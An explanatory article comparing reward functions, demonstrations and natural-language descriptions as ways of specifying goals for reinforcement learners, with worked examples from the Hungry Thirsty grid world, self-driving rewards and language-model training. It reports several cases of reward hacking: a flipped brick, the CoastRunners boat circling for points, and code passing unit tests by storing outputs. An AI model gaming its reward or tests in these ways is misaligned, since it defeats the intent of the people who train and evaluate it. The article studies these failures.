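# Specifying human intentions for reinforcement learning: reward functions, demonstrations and natural language compared

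## What a reinforcement learner has to be told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a conversation, and receives numbers called rewards. Training changes the learner so that it collects more reward. The method took a program past the best human Go players in 2016, and it is now a growing part of how companies train language models. The method does not supply the goal, so somebody has to choose the rewards or the process that produces them, and training will push the learner toward whatever earns the most reward.

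This job is usually called specification, which CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want it to do. It is sometimes easy. For example, a designer can say fairly exactly what it means to pick out the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light. Household chores are much harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A robot trained on a simple approximation often scores well but leaves its owner dissatisfied.

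People have three main ways to tell a reinforcement learner what they want. They can write a rule that computes the reward, show the learner examples of the behaviour, or describe the behaviour in ordinary words and have a language model turn the description into a training signal. All three methods use the same few basic terms.

### States, actions and return

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces that vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the learner's current situation, here a room temperature of, say, 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, here +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a sensible one here switches the heater on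 below 70°F and off above it. Physics determines how fast the room warms and cools, and the learner can influence this only through the switch. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings. Over many episodes, each a run from a starting state to an end, the learner shifts towards the actions that led to more reward.

"More reward" needs a definition, because an episode contains many steps. The quantity the learner maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

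$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. When chance is involved, the learner maximises the average return over the episodes its policy would produce.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule of thumb for the discount factor: the learner takes account of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. That is about 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only two with $\gamma = 0.5$. A reward nine steps away keeps 91% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.2% with $\gamma = 0.5$. The discount factor is part of the specification because it tells the learner how far ahead to look, though practitioners tend to treat it as a technical setting.

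A reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of its rewards, not the reward at each step. It will take a bad step if enough good ones follow. It will also choose a modest reward that it can collect repeatedly over a large one if reaching the large one means losing too much reward along the way. People who write rewards often forget this, and a very small world is enough to show what happens when they do.

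### The Hungry Thirsty world

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a world called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The world is a four-by-four grid in which walls block some of the moves between squares. Food and water are in two different corners, chosen at random. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the learner can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

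The learner is hungry at any step unless it ate on the step before, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the learner is not hungry. The best policy is therefore to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink, and walk back to the food.

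A reward function in this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward depends on nothing else, including the learner's position. The table compares the list that copies the success measure with one that a reinforcement learning expert wrote for Booth and colleagues.

| State | Entry | Copy of the success measure | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
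| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | c | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | d | 1 | 1.0 |

The policy with the highest return under the expert's list is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the list looks reasonable. It puts the best state at the top and the worst at the bottom, and it gives a little credit for having drunk, which is a necessary step towards eating.

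Rough arithmetic, without discounting, explains why. In the hardest layout, nine steps separate the water from the food. Suppose the learner sets out and doesn't become thirsty on the way. It collects 0.3 on each of nine steps, then 1.0 on each of about ten steps of eating, since thirst takes ten steps to arrive on average, and then −1.0 on each of nine steps back, hungry and thirsty. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas the learner earns about 8.4 by drinking for the same 28 steps. Most trips would go worse, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is $0.9^9$, or 39%. Each of the four rewards is defensible on its own, but added up along a path they favor staying at the water.

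### What the person wants, specifies and gets

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes three easily confused things: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies for the system to learn, and what the system actually does. In the grid world, the expert wanted a well-fed learner but specified four numbers that favour a learner that drinks until the episode ends. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, as distinct from what the person wants.

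A reinforcement learner can fail because the specification doesn't capture what its designer wants, or because its behaviour doesn't meet the specification, and the two failures need different remedies. More training will help a learner that starves because training stopped before it found the food. But if it starves because drinking earns more reward than eating, more training will only make it starve more consistently.

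A specification is *underspecified* when several behaviours satisfy it equally well and the person does not want all of them. In the thermostat example, one policy might switch the heater on and off every few seconds, while another might run it in long, even spells. Both earn the same reward as long as they keep the room within two degrees of the target. The owner, who pays for the repairs, would much prefer the second, but the reward does not distinguish between them, so chance details of training determine which one the learner adopts.

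A specification is *misspecified* when its best-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour wanted. The expert's list [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] is misspecified because it expresses a definite but wrong preference between drinking for ever and going to find food.

A learner engages in *reward hacking* when it scores highly on the proxy reward in a way the author did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind call this specification gaming, and compare it to a student who gets good marks for homework by copying someone else's answers. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois reproduce a DeepMind example with toy bricks. The programmers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one, and set the reward to the height of the red brick's bottom face. The learner turned the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue one.

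The last two terms overlap in practice, since the brick reward was also misspecified. But misspecification is a property of the reward and exists before anyone trains on it. It may do no harm until a learner finds the behaviour that exploits it.

### Three routes from intention to training signal

The direct way to specify a task is to write the reward function. In the grid world this takes four numbers. In the simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used as tests, it takes a formula over distances, positions and velocities. The designer has to define success using quantities a program can measure, but does not have to know how to achieve it. As Roy points out, being able to rate solutions is enough, and this leaves the learner free to find a better one than the designer could have produced. In their standard textbook, which Booth and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto advise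 using the reward to communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

A demonstration is a recording of the situations and actions as someone performs the task. For Hungry Thirsty, the demonstrations would be episodes in which a person steers the learner between the two corners. *Behaviour cloning* then trains a policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. This is supervised learning, which fits a program to labelled examples, and it needs no reward. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour and trains a learner on that. Both methods need someone who can do the task, or at least steer a machine through it. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape as a case where people mostly cannot.

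The newest option is a *natural-language specification*, a description in ordinary words. For the grid world, one sentence might be enough: "Keep the creature fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible." A reinforcement learning algorithm cannot maximise a sentence, so a language model has to interpret it. The model can score a record of behaviour against the description, write the reward function as a program, or pick which of two behaviours fits the description better. Researchers tried to specify tasks in language before large language models existed, but according to Roy, the early systems could handle only concepts and relations between objects that their designers had defined beforehand.

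### Preference comparisons

A *preference comparison* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. Methods based on reward functions, demonstrations and natural language all use such comparisons. They are attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither perform nor score with a number.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues made standard, a person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, called a *reward model*, then learns to assign a reward to every step so that the clips people chose tend to have higher total rewards. The learner trains on these rewards as it would on any others, while the person judges new clips and the network continues to train on those judgements.

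To get from judgements to numbers the method needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $A$, that is, its return without discounting. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

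The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in returns into a probability. Equal returns give a probability of 50%. Suppose the reward is one point per fed step, and clip $A$ shows five fed steps while clip $B$ shows three. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that 88% of judgements will favour $A$. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the odds of a win.

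Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises the loss $-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$. If the model scores the chosen clip three points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05 and the model hardly changes. If it scores the chosen clip three points below, the loss is 3.05 and the correction is large. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%.

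The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a raw score means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as deliberately minimal, with no claim that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve. The model provides a workable link between labels and optimisation, but a reward model fitted this way is still a proxy.

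The judge does not have to be a person either. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that picked whichever clip had earned more under the task's hand-written reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to compare scenes of a simulated robot arm attempting a task. It fits two formulas to the model's answers, one of which is Bradley–Terry. Comparisons can also come from rankings, as in work Roy describes where people rank imperfect demonstrations.

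### How a language model learns

Language models can be both tools for specifying goals and learners themselves. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the web. Developers then train it on example prompts with good answers, which is behaviour cloning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is treated as a single action, with one reward at the end and usually no discounting. In some stages the reward comes from a reward model fitted to preference comparisons between answers, and in others it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

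Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an openly documented model, on about a million examples, about a million preference pairs, and then about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. When developers train against a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. They do this because the reward model is only a proxy, and training without a restraint tends to over-optimise it.

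## The case for writing the reward function

The case for writing the reward function by hand rests on the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. If it holds for a task, some reward function expresses that task exactly, and the designer only has to find it. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single number can cover weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and a taste for risk or a dislike of it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes this passage and disputes it.

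A written reward is also usually only a few lines long, so colleagues can read it, run it on a recorded episode and argue about a weight before anyone trains anything. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If a robot in a maze gets −1 on every step until it reaches the exit, the return is minus the number of steps it took, and the best policy takes the fewest steps on average. If a game-playing program gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its average return is its probability of winning. The scores of a reward model fitted to preference comparisons have no such meaning.

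Reading a reward function can also expose its mistakes before anyone trains an agent on it. Knox reproduces one that Min and colleagues published in 2019 for a self-driving car. At each step the car receives (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed in km/h, between 40 and 80. It gains 0.5 for overtaking, and loses 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h the speed term is 1 per step, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh the penalty for a collision.

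Finally, a written reward does not limit the learner to human ability. Knox argues that a learner given a well-formulated problem can go far beyond what people can demonstrate or identify by comparison.

### Answers that a program can check

Some of the best evidence for writing the reward function now comes from language models. Developers give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches and 0 otherwise. For programming, they run the model's code against unit tests, small checks that pair an input with the output the code should produce. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the last stage of training for Tülu 3 used it.

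The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such rewards much more heavily for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. One rule compared the final answer with the known one, a compiler ran programs against test cases, and another rule rewarded the model for marking which part of its output was reasoning and which was the answer. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for R1-Zero because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking at that scale. The method also suits mathematical proofs, because proof-checking software such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. A faulty proof therefore earns no reward, however convincing it sounds.

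A written reward suits these tasks because the designer can define success exactly. Each answer also earns a single reward at the end, so rewards cannot add up over many steps to favor unintended behavior, as they did for the expert whose learner drank forever.

Unit tests are still a proxy. A program can pass them by storing the expected outputs, and tests of its output don't measure whether anyone can maintain the code. Most requests to a language model, such as those for advice about a job offer, have no automatic checker.

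### What a reward function cannot express

Some goals are hard to express as a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who uses one has to assume that any two outcomes can be ranked and that every good can be traded for every other at some rate. The reward for a household robot, for example, must set how many seconds of saved time make up for a scuffed wall, even if the owner has no such rate in mind.

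Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a sharper limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The ordinary kind of reward function, called a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For some sets of policies, no such reward can make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a bathroom, and can use a red cloth or a blue one in each. The owner doesn't mind which cloth goes where, as long as the robot never uses the same one in both rooms, so the acceptable policies are red then blue and blue then red. The reward for wiping the bathroom cannot depend on what happened in the kitchen, so both policies can be optimal only if the two cloths are equally good in each room. But then using red in both rooms, or blue in both, is just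 as good. This kind of reward also can't express an instruction to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever it is.

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that determines whether any reward function can express a given task in a finite environment whose workings the designer knows. It turns the task into a list of inequalities, then either finds a reward function that satisfies them all or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately while no single reward function expresses it in both, so a reward function written for one environment may not express the same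 task in another.

It is less clear how much these limits matter in practice. People do not usually want a random set of policies from a machine. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that one of the counterexamples depends on two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, a difference few owners would care about. Designers can also extend the format. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Another option is to keep the reward a single number but let it depend on earlier events.

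### Reward machines and formal task languages

A *reward machine* is a small flow chart with a finite number of stages, rules for moving between them, and a separate reward function for each stage. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in full.

In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a stage where nothing earns a reward. When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to a second stage, where arriving at the office earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either stage ends the episode with no reward. Arriving at the office therefore earns 1 or 0 depending on whether the robot fetched the coffee first. A Markov reward based on position alone could not make that distinction. The learner observes the current stage along with its own position,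 so the problem is Markov again. It can also use the machine to split the task into parts, which let it learn from less experience in the experiments. The cloth problem needs only one stage for "red already used" and one for "blue already used".

A designer can also specify a task in a formal language such as linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The coffee task becomes "eventually reach the coffee and, after that, eventually the office, and always avoid the decorations". Software can translate formulas like this into reward machines. A reward machine has finitely many stages, so it cannot keep an open-ended count of how often the robot has visited a place. Someone also has to write the code that detects coffee and decorations, which is easy in a grid and much harder with a camera.

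### Reward shaping

A reward that expresses the task perfectly may still be useless for learning it. If a robot earns 1 at the exit of a large maze and 0 everywhere else, a random policy may never reach the exit. Every attempt then earns 0, which gives training no basis for improving the policy. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Rewarding each move towards the goal, the obvious hint to give a learner, can keep it from getting there. Knox considers a grid in which every move towards the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. The return is then the number of moves towards the goal, which a learner can increase without limit by stepping back and forth, so its best policy is never to arrive. In the 1990s, a learner riding a simulated bicycle went in circles for the same reason. Its designers had rewarded it for riding towards its destination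 and had not penalised it for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known bugs of this sort to the form of the bonus, and found a form that is safe. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. Every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

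where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding these bonuses over a whole run gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state the learner passes through enters the sum twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the learner cannot influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In an episode that ends, a term for the last state also remains, so the designer gives every end state a potential of zero. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use the same cancellation to prove that the whole ranking of behaviours from a common start stays the same.

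In Knox's grid, the potential could be minus the number of moves to the goal. Without discounting, each move towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward and each move away subtracts 1, so going round in a circle adds nothing overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem guarantees that the hint will do no harm, but not that it will speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared safe bonuses with the usual kind on a humanoid robot and found that the safe ones made learning only marginally faster. However, results with the safe bonuses depended much less on how large the designers made them.

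Designers sometimes unknowingly adopt a reward that someone else meant only as a hint. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored 20% more on average than human players. People who play the game treat the points as an incentive to race well, but earning points was the learner's entire task.

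### A reward that is right in one layout and wrong in another

The fault can be much harder to see than a burning boat. In the Hungry Thirsty world, the list [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] gives the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. It stays close to the success measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], but adds a penalty for the worst state and a reward of 0.5 as a hint to drink.

Suppose the food and the water are $d$ moves apart. One cycle consists of about ten steps of eating at 1 each, $d$ steps to the water at −1 each, one drink at 0.5, and $d$ steps back at 0.5 each. The average reward per step is

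$$\frac{10 - d + 0.5 + 0.5d}{10 + d + 1 + d} = \frac{10.5 - 0.5d}{11 + 2d}$$

A learner that stands at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 a step.

| Moves between food and water | Going back and forth, per step | Drinking for ever, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

When food and water are in adjacent corners, three moves apart, the best policy is the one the designer wants, but when they are in opposite corners, six moves apart, the best policy is to drink until the episode ends. This calculation is simplified for illustration and does not come from Booth and colleagues. It leaves out discounting, the inner walls (which stretch the longest trip to nine moves) and thirst that begins on the walk or at the water, but the problem doesn't depend on these details. A designer who tested the list with food and water close together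 would see a well-fed learner and have no reason to change anything.

Following the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the designer can fix this by rewarding the drink that ends the thirst and subtracting that reward when thirst returns, instead of rewarding every step without thirst. The agent then gains no reward in the long run from standing at the water.

### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues set out to measure how often such mistakes happen. They first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, training a learner, watching what it did, adjusting the reward and starting again. Seven had changed a reward to close a loophole, and 13 had changed one because learning had stalled.

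This habit risks overfitting. A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well with it may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. To test this, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then discarded the obviously wrong lists, leaving 5,196. They trained learners on every list with Q-learning, a basic algorithm, under different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the learner's estimates). Then they ranked the lists by how long the learners stayed fed and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

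The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. With the list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], learners had about 94,000 fed steps during training at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99. The changes in ranking between learning rates are overfitting in the strict sense, but those between discount factors are not, because the discount factor, unlike the learning rate, is part of the specification.

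Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, takes longer to train, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms using only 107 lists, all written by people. Correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One list, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], produced 232,055 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The same experiment also gives some support to plain rewards, because the best of the 107 lists for both A2C and PPO, a widely used algorithm, was [0, 0, 1, 1], the bare success measure.

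The lists came from a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 25 submitted a reward that was right when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 had one that was still right when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16, or 53%, had failed to specify the task, in a world with sixteen squares and four numbers to choose. (The first twelve people worked on a larger grid, with 36 squares, and did worse.)

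Overfitting was also common. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had passed over an earlier attempt that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test, since a much better result with a single algorithm is enough to count as overfitting. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

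Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest a cause. Some 83% of them ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, but the learner adds up its rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned accumulation, and non-experts who reward a learner by hand make the same mistake. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the learner at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. By the rough sum above, going back and forth under that list earns 0.70 a step when the trip is three moves and 0.50 when it is nine. The latter is no better than drinking for ever, even before accounting for thirst interrupting a trip. Booth and colleagues found that the learner stays at the water in the farthest layout.

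The study covered one hour's work in one small world, and seven of the experts were undergraduates. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], so the hints that almost everyone added were unnecessary. The study is therefore stronger evidence against how people write rewards than against written rewards themselves.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published rewards, which their designers had far longer to think about, have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them the reward included shaping, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Of the ten papers it examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the real objective or argued that it was safe. All eight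 teams that explained their design process had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues then compared the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. They could work out the answer for nine papers, and in seven the car that crashed had the higher return. The reason is the same one that misled the experts in the grid. If each of four steps of progress earns 1 and the crash subtracts 1, the drive totals 3 and the parked car gets 0.

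A second test measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $p$ be the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The break-even probability of arriving, $p$, is then 5/6, so a policy that crashes on one drive in seven would have a higher return than leaving the car at home, even though the numbers look cautious. On trips of 10 km, the break-even point is a crash every 55 km. To raise it to 100,000 km, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −100,000.

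Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that all nine reward functions allow more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would have. Even the strictest allows about 2,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair for one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

A designer might make the penalty lenient on purpose. With a realistic penalty, a learner that still drives badly would correctly learn not to move, and would never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this problem but suggest starting with a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In their view, the true reward describes the task, which doesn't change with the learner's skill. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still paid too little attention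 to reward design.

### Better tools for writing rewards

Supporters of written rewards reply that most of these faults are easy to find, but designers have lacked the tools to look for them. The parked-car test needs only arithmetic and no training. It is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Others test whether the reward omits something that matters or counts the same thing twice. These two checks are hard to apply to a reward model because it has no list of terms to inspect.

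Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison of rankings into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some recorded episodes, the reward function ranks the same episodes by their returns, and the coefficient measures how far the two orders agree:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (full agreement).

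Their example uses the driving numbers above and adds a gamble, a policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. Arriving, parking, crashing and the gamble make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A designer can add a harmless hint in the form of a potential-based bonus without changing the coefficient, as long as the episodes in each pair start from the same place.

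Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The rewards came from the experts' lists published by Booth and colleagues, and some were rescaled. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward values, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. However, the test favored the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the success measure itself, which a real project would not have, and because the test did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

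In a later, harder trial, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time a person had judged the video clips. Learners trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The size of the gain is very uncertain, because there were only six designers in one group and five in the other, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Designers who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

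Because this work was laborious, the researchers automated it. They made a smooth version of the coefficient and trained reward models on human comparisons to maximise it. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, these models captured different driving styles better than models trained with the standard loss for comparisons. But the reward was now learned from data rather than written by a person. Even the manual version of the tool needs a person to say which behaviour is better, so a designer who checks a formula with it is already collecting data from which a program could learn a reward function.

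## The case for demonstrations

Most adults can drive, but hardly any could write down the reward function they drive by. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the things a driver weighs on a highway: the gap to the car ahead, the distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A written reward function needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence, even though they could drive competently. They point out that parents teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating, not by reciting weights.

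Behaviour also shows trade-offs that the person would not have thought to mention. A driver who swerves onto the hard shoulder to avoid a collision shows that they consider a collision worse than leaving the road, without choosing a number for either. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what people are optimising when they ride a bicycle, a question few cyclists could answer. Parr adds that inferring the reward from behaviour makes less obvious sense in a field like finance, where the reward is already known to be money.

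Demonstrations help with learning as well as with specification. A random policy may never find the exit of a large maze, but a recording of someone walking there gives the learner something to learn from at the start. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that practitioners often prefer imitation partly because it needs no exploration and therefore less experience, and because training is often much more stable.

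### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, starts with an expert performing the task $n$ times. In the Hungry Thirsty world, each episode gives 200 pairs of a state and an action, for example "at the food, hungry, not thirsty: eat". The designer then picks a type of policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every action, and training adjusts the network to minimise

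$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi\big(a^i_t \mid s^i_t\big)$$

where $s^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the state and the expert's action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. A step on which the network gave the expert's action a probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the sum, and a step on which it gave 1% adds 4.6. The learner does not act in the environment until training is over.

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning applied to a language model, with written answers as the demonstrations. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the loss is the one above.

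### Why errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a program handles in use resemble the ones it trained on. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver. The human never strayed far from the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to return to it.

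Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how much this can cost. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. An episode has $T$ steps, and a bad step costs at most 1. A mistake at step $t$ can put the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it may do badly on all the remaining steps. Adding up the possible losses gives roughly

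$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

The theorem bounds the extra cost relative to the expert by $\varepsilon T^2$, and in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

Suppose a learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. On average, it loses about 19 steps in a 200-step episode and about 71 in a 400-step episode, nearly four times as many. With the same error rate, a learner that recovered at once from every mistake would lose an average of 0.2 steps in the shorter episode and 0.4 in the longer.

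Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. They trained a simple steering program on a human player's laps. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because a good player's laps are similar and contain few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the program imitating the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do when standing right next to one.

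### DAgger

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the places where the learner actually ends up. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. That policy runs in the environment, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
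4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

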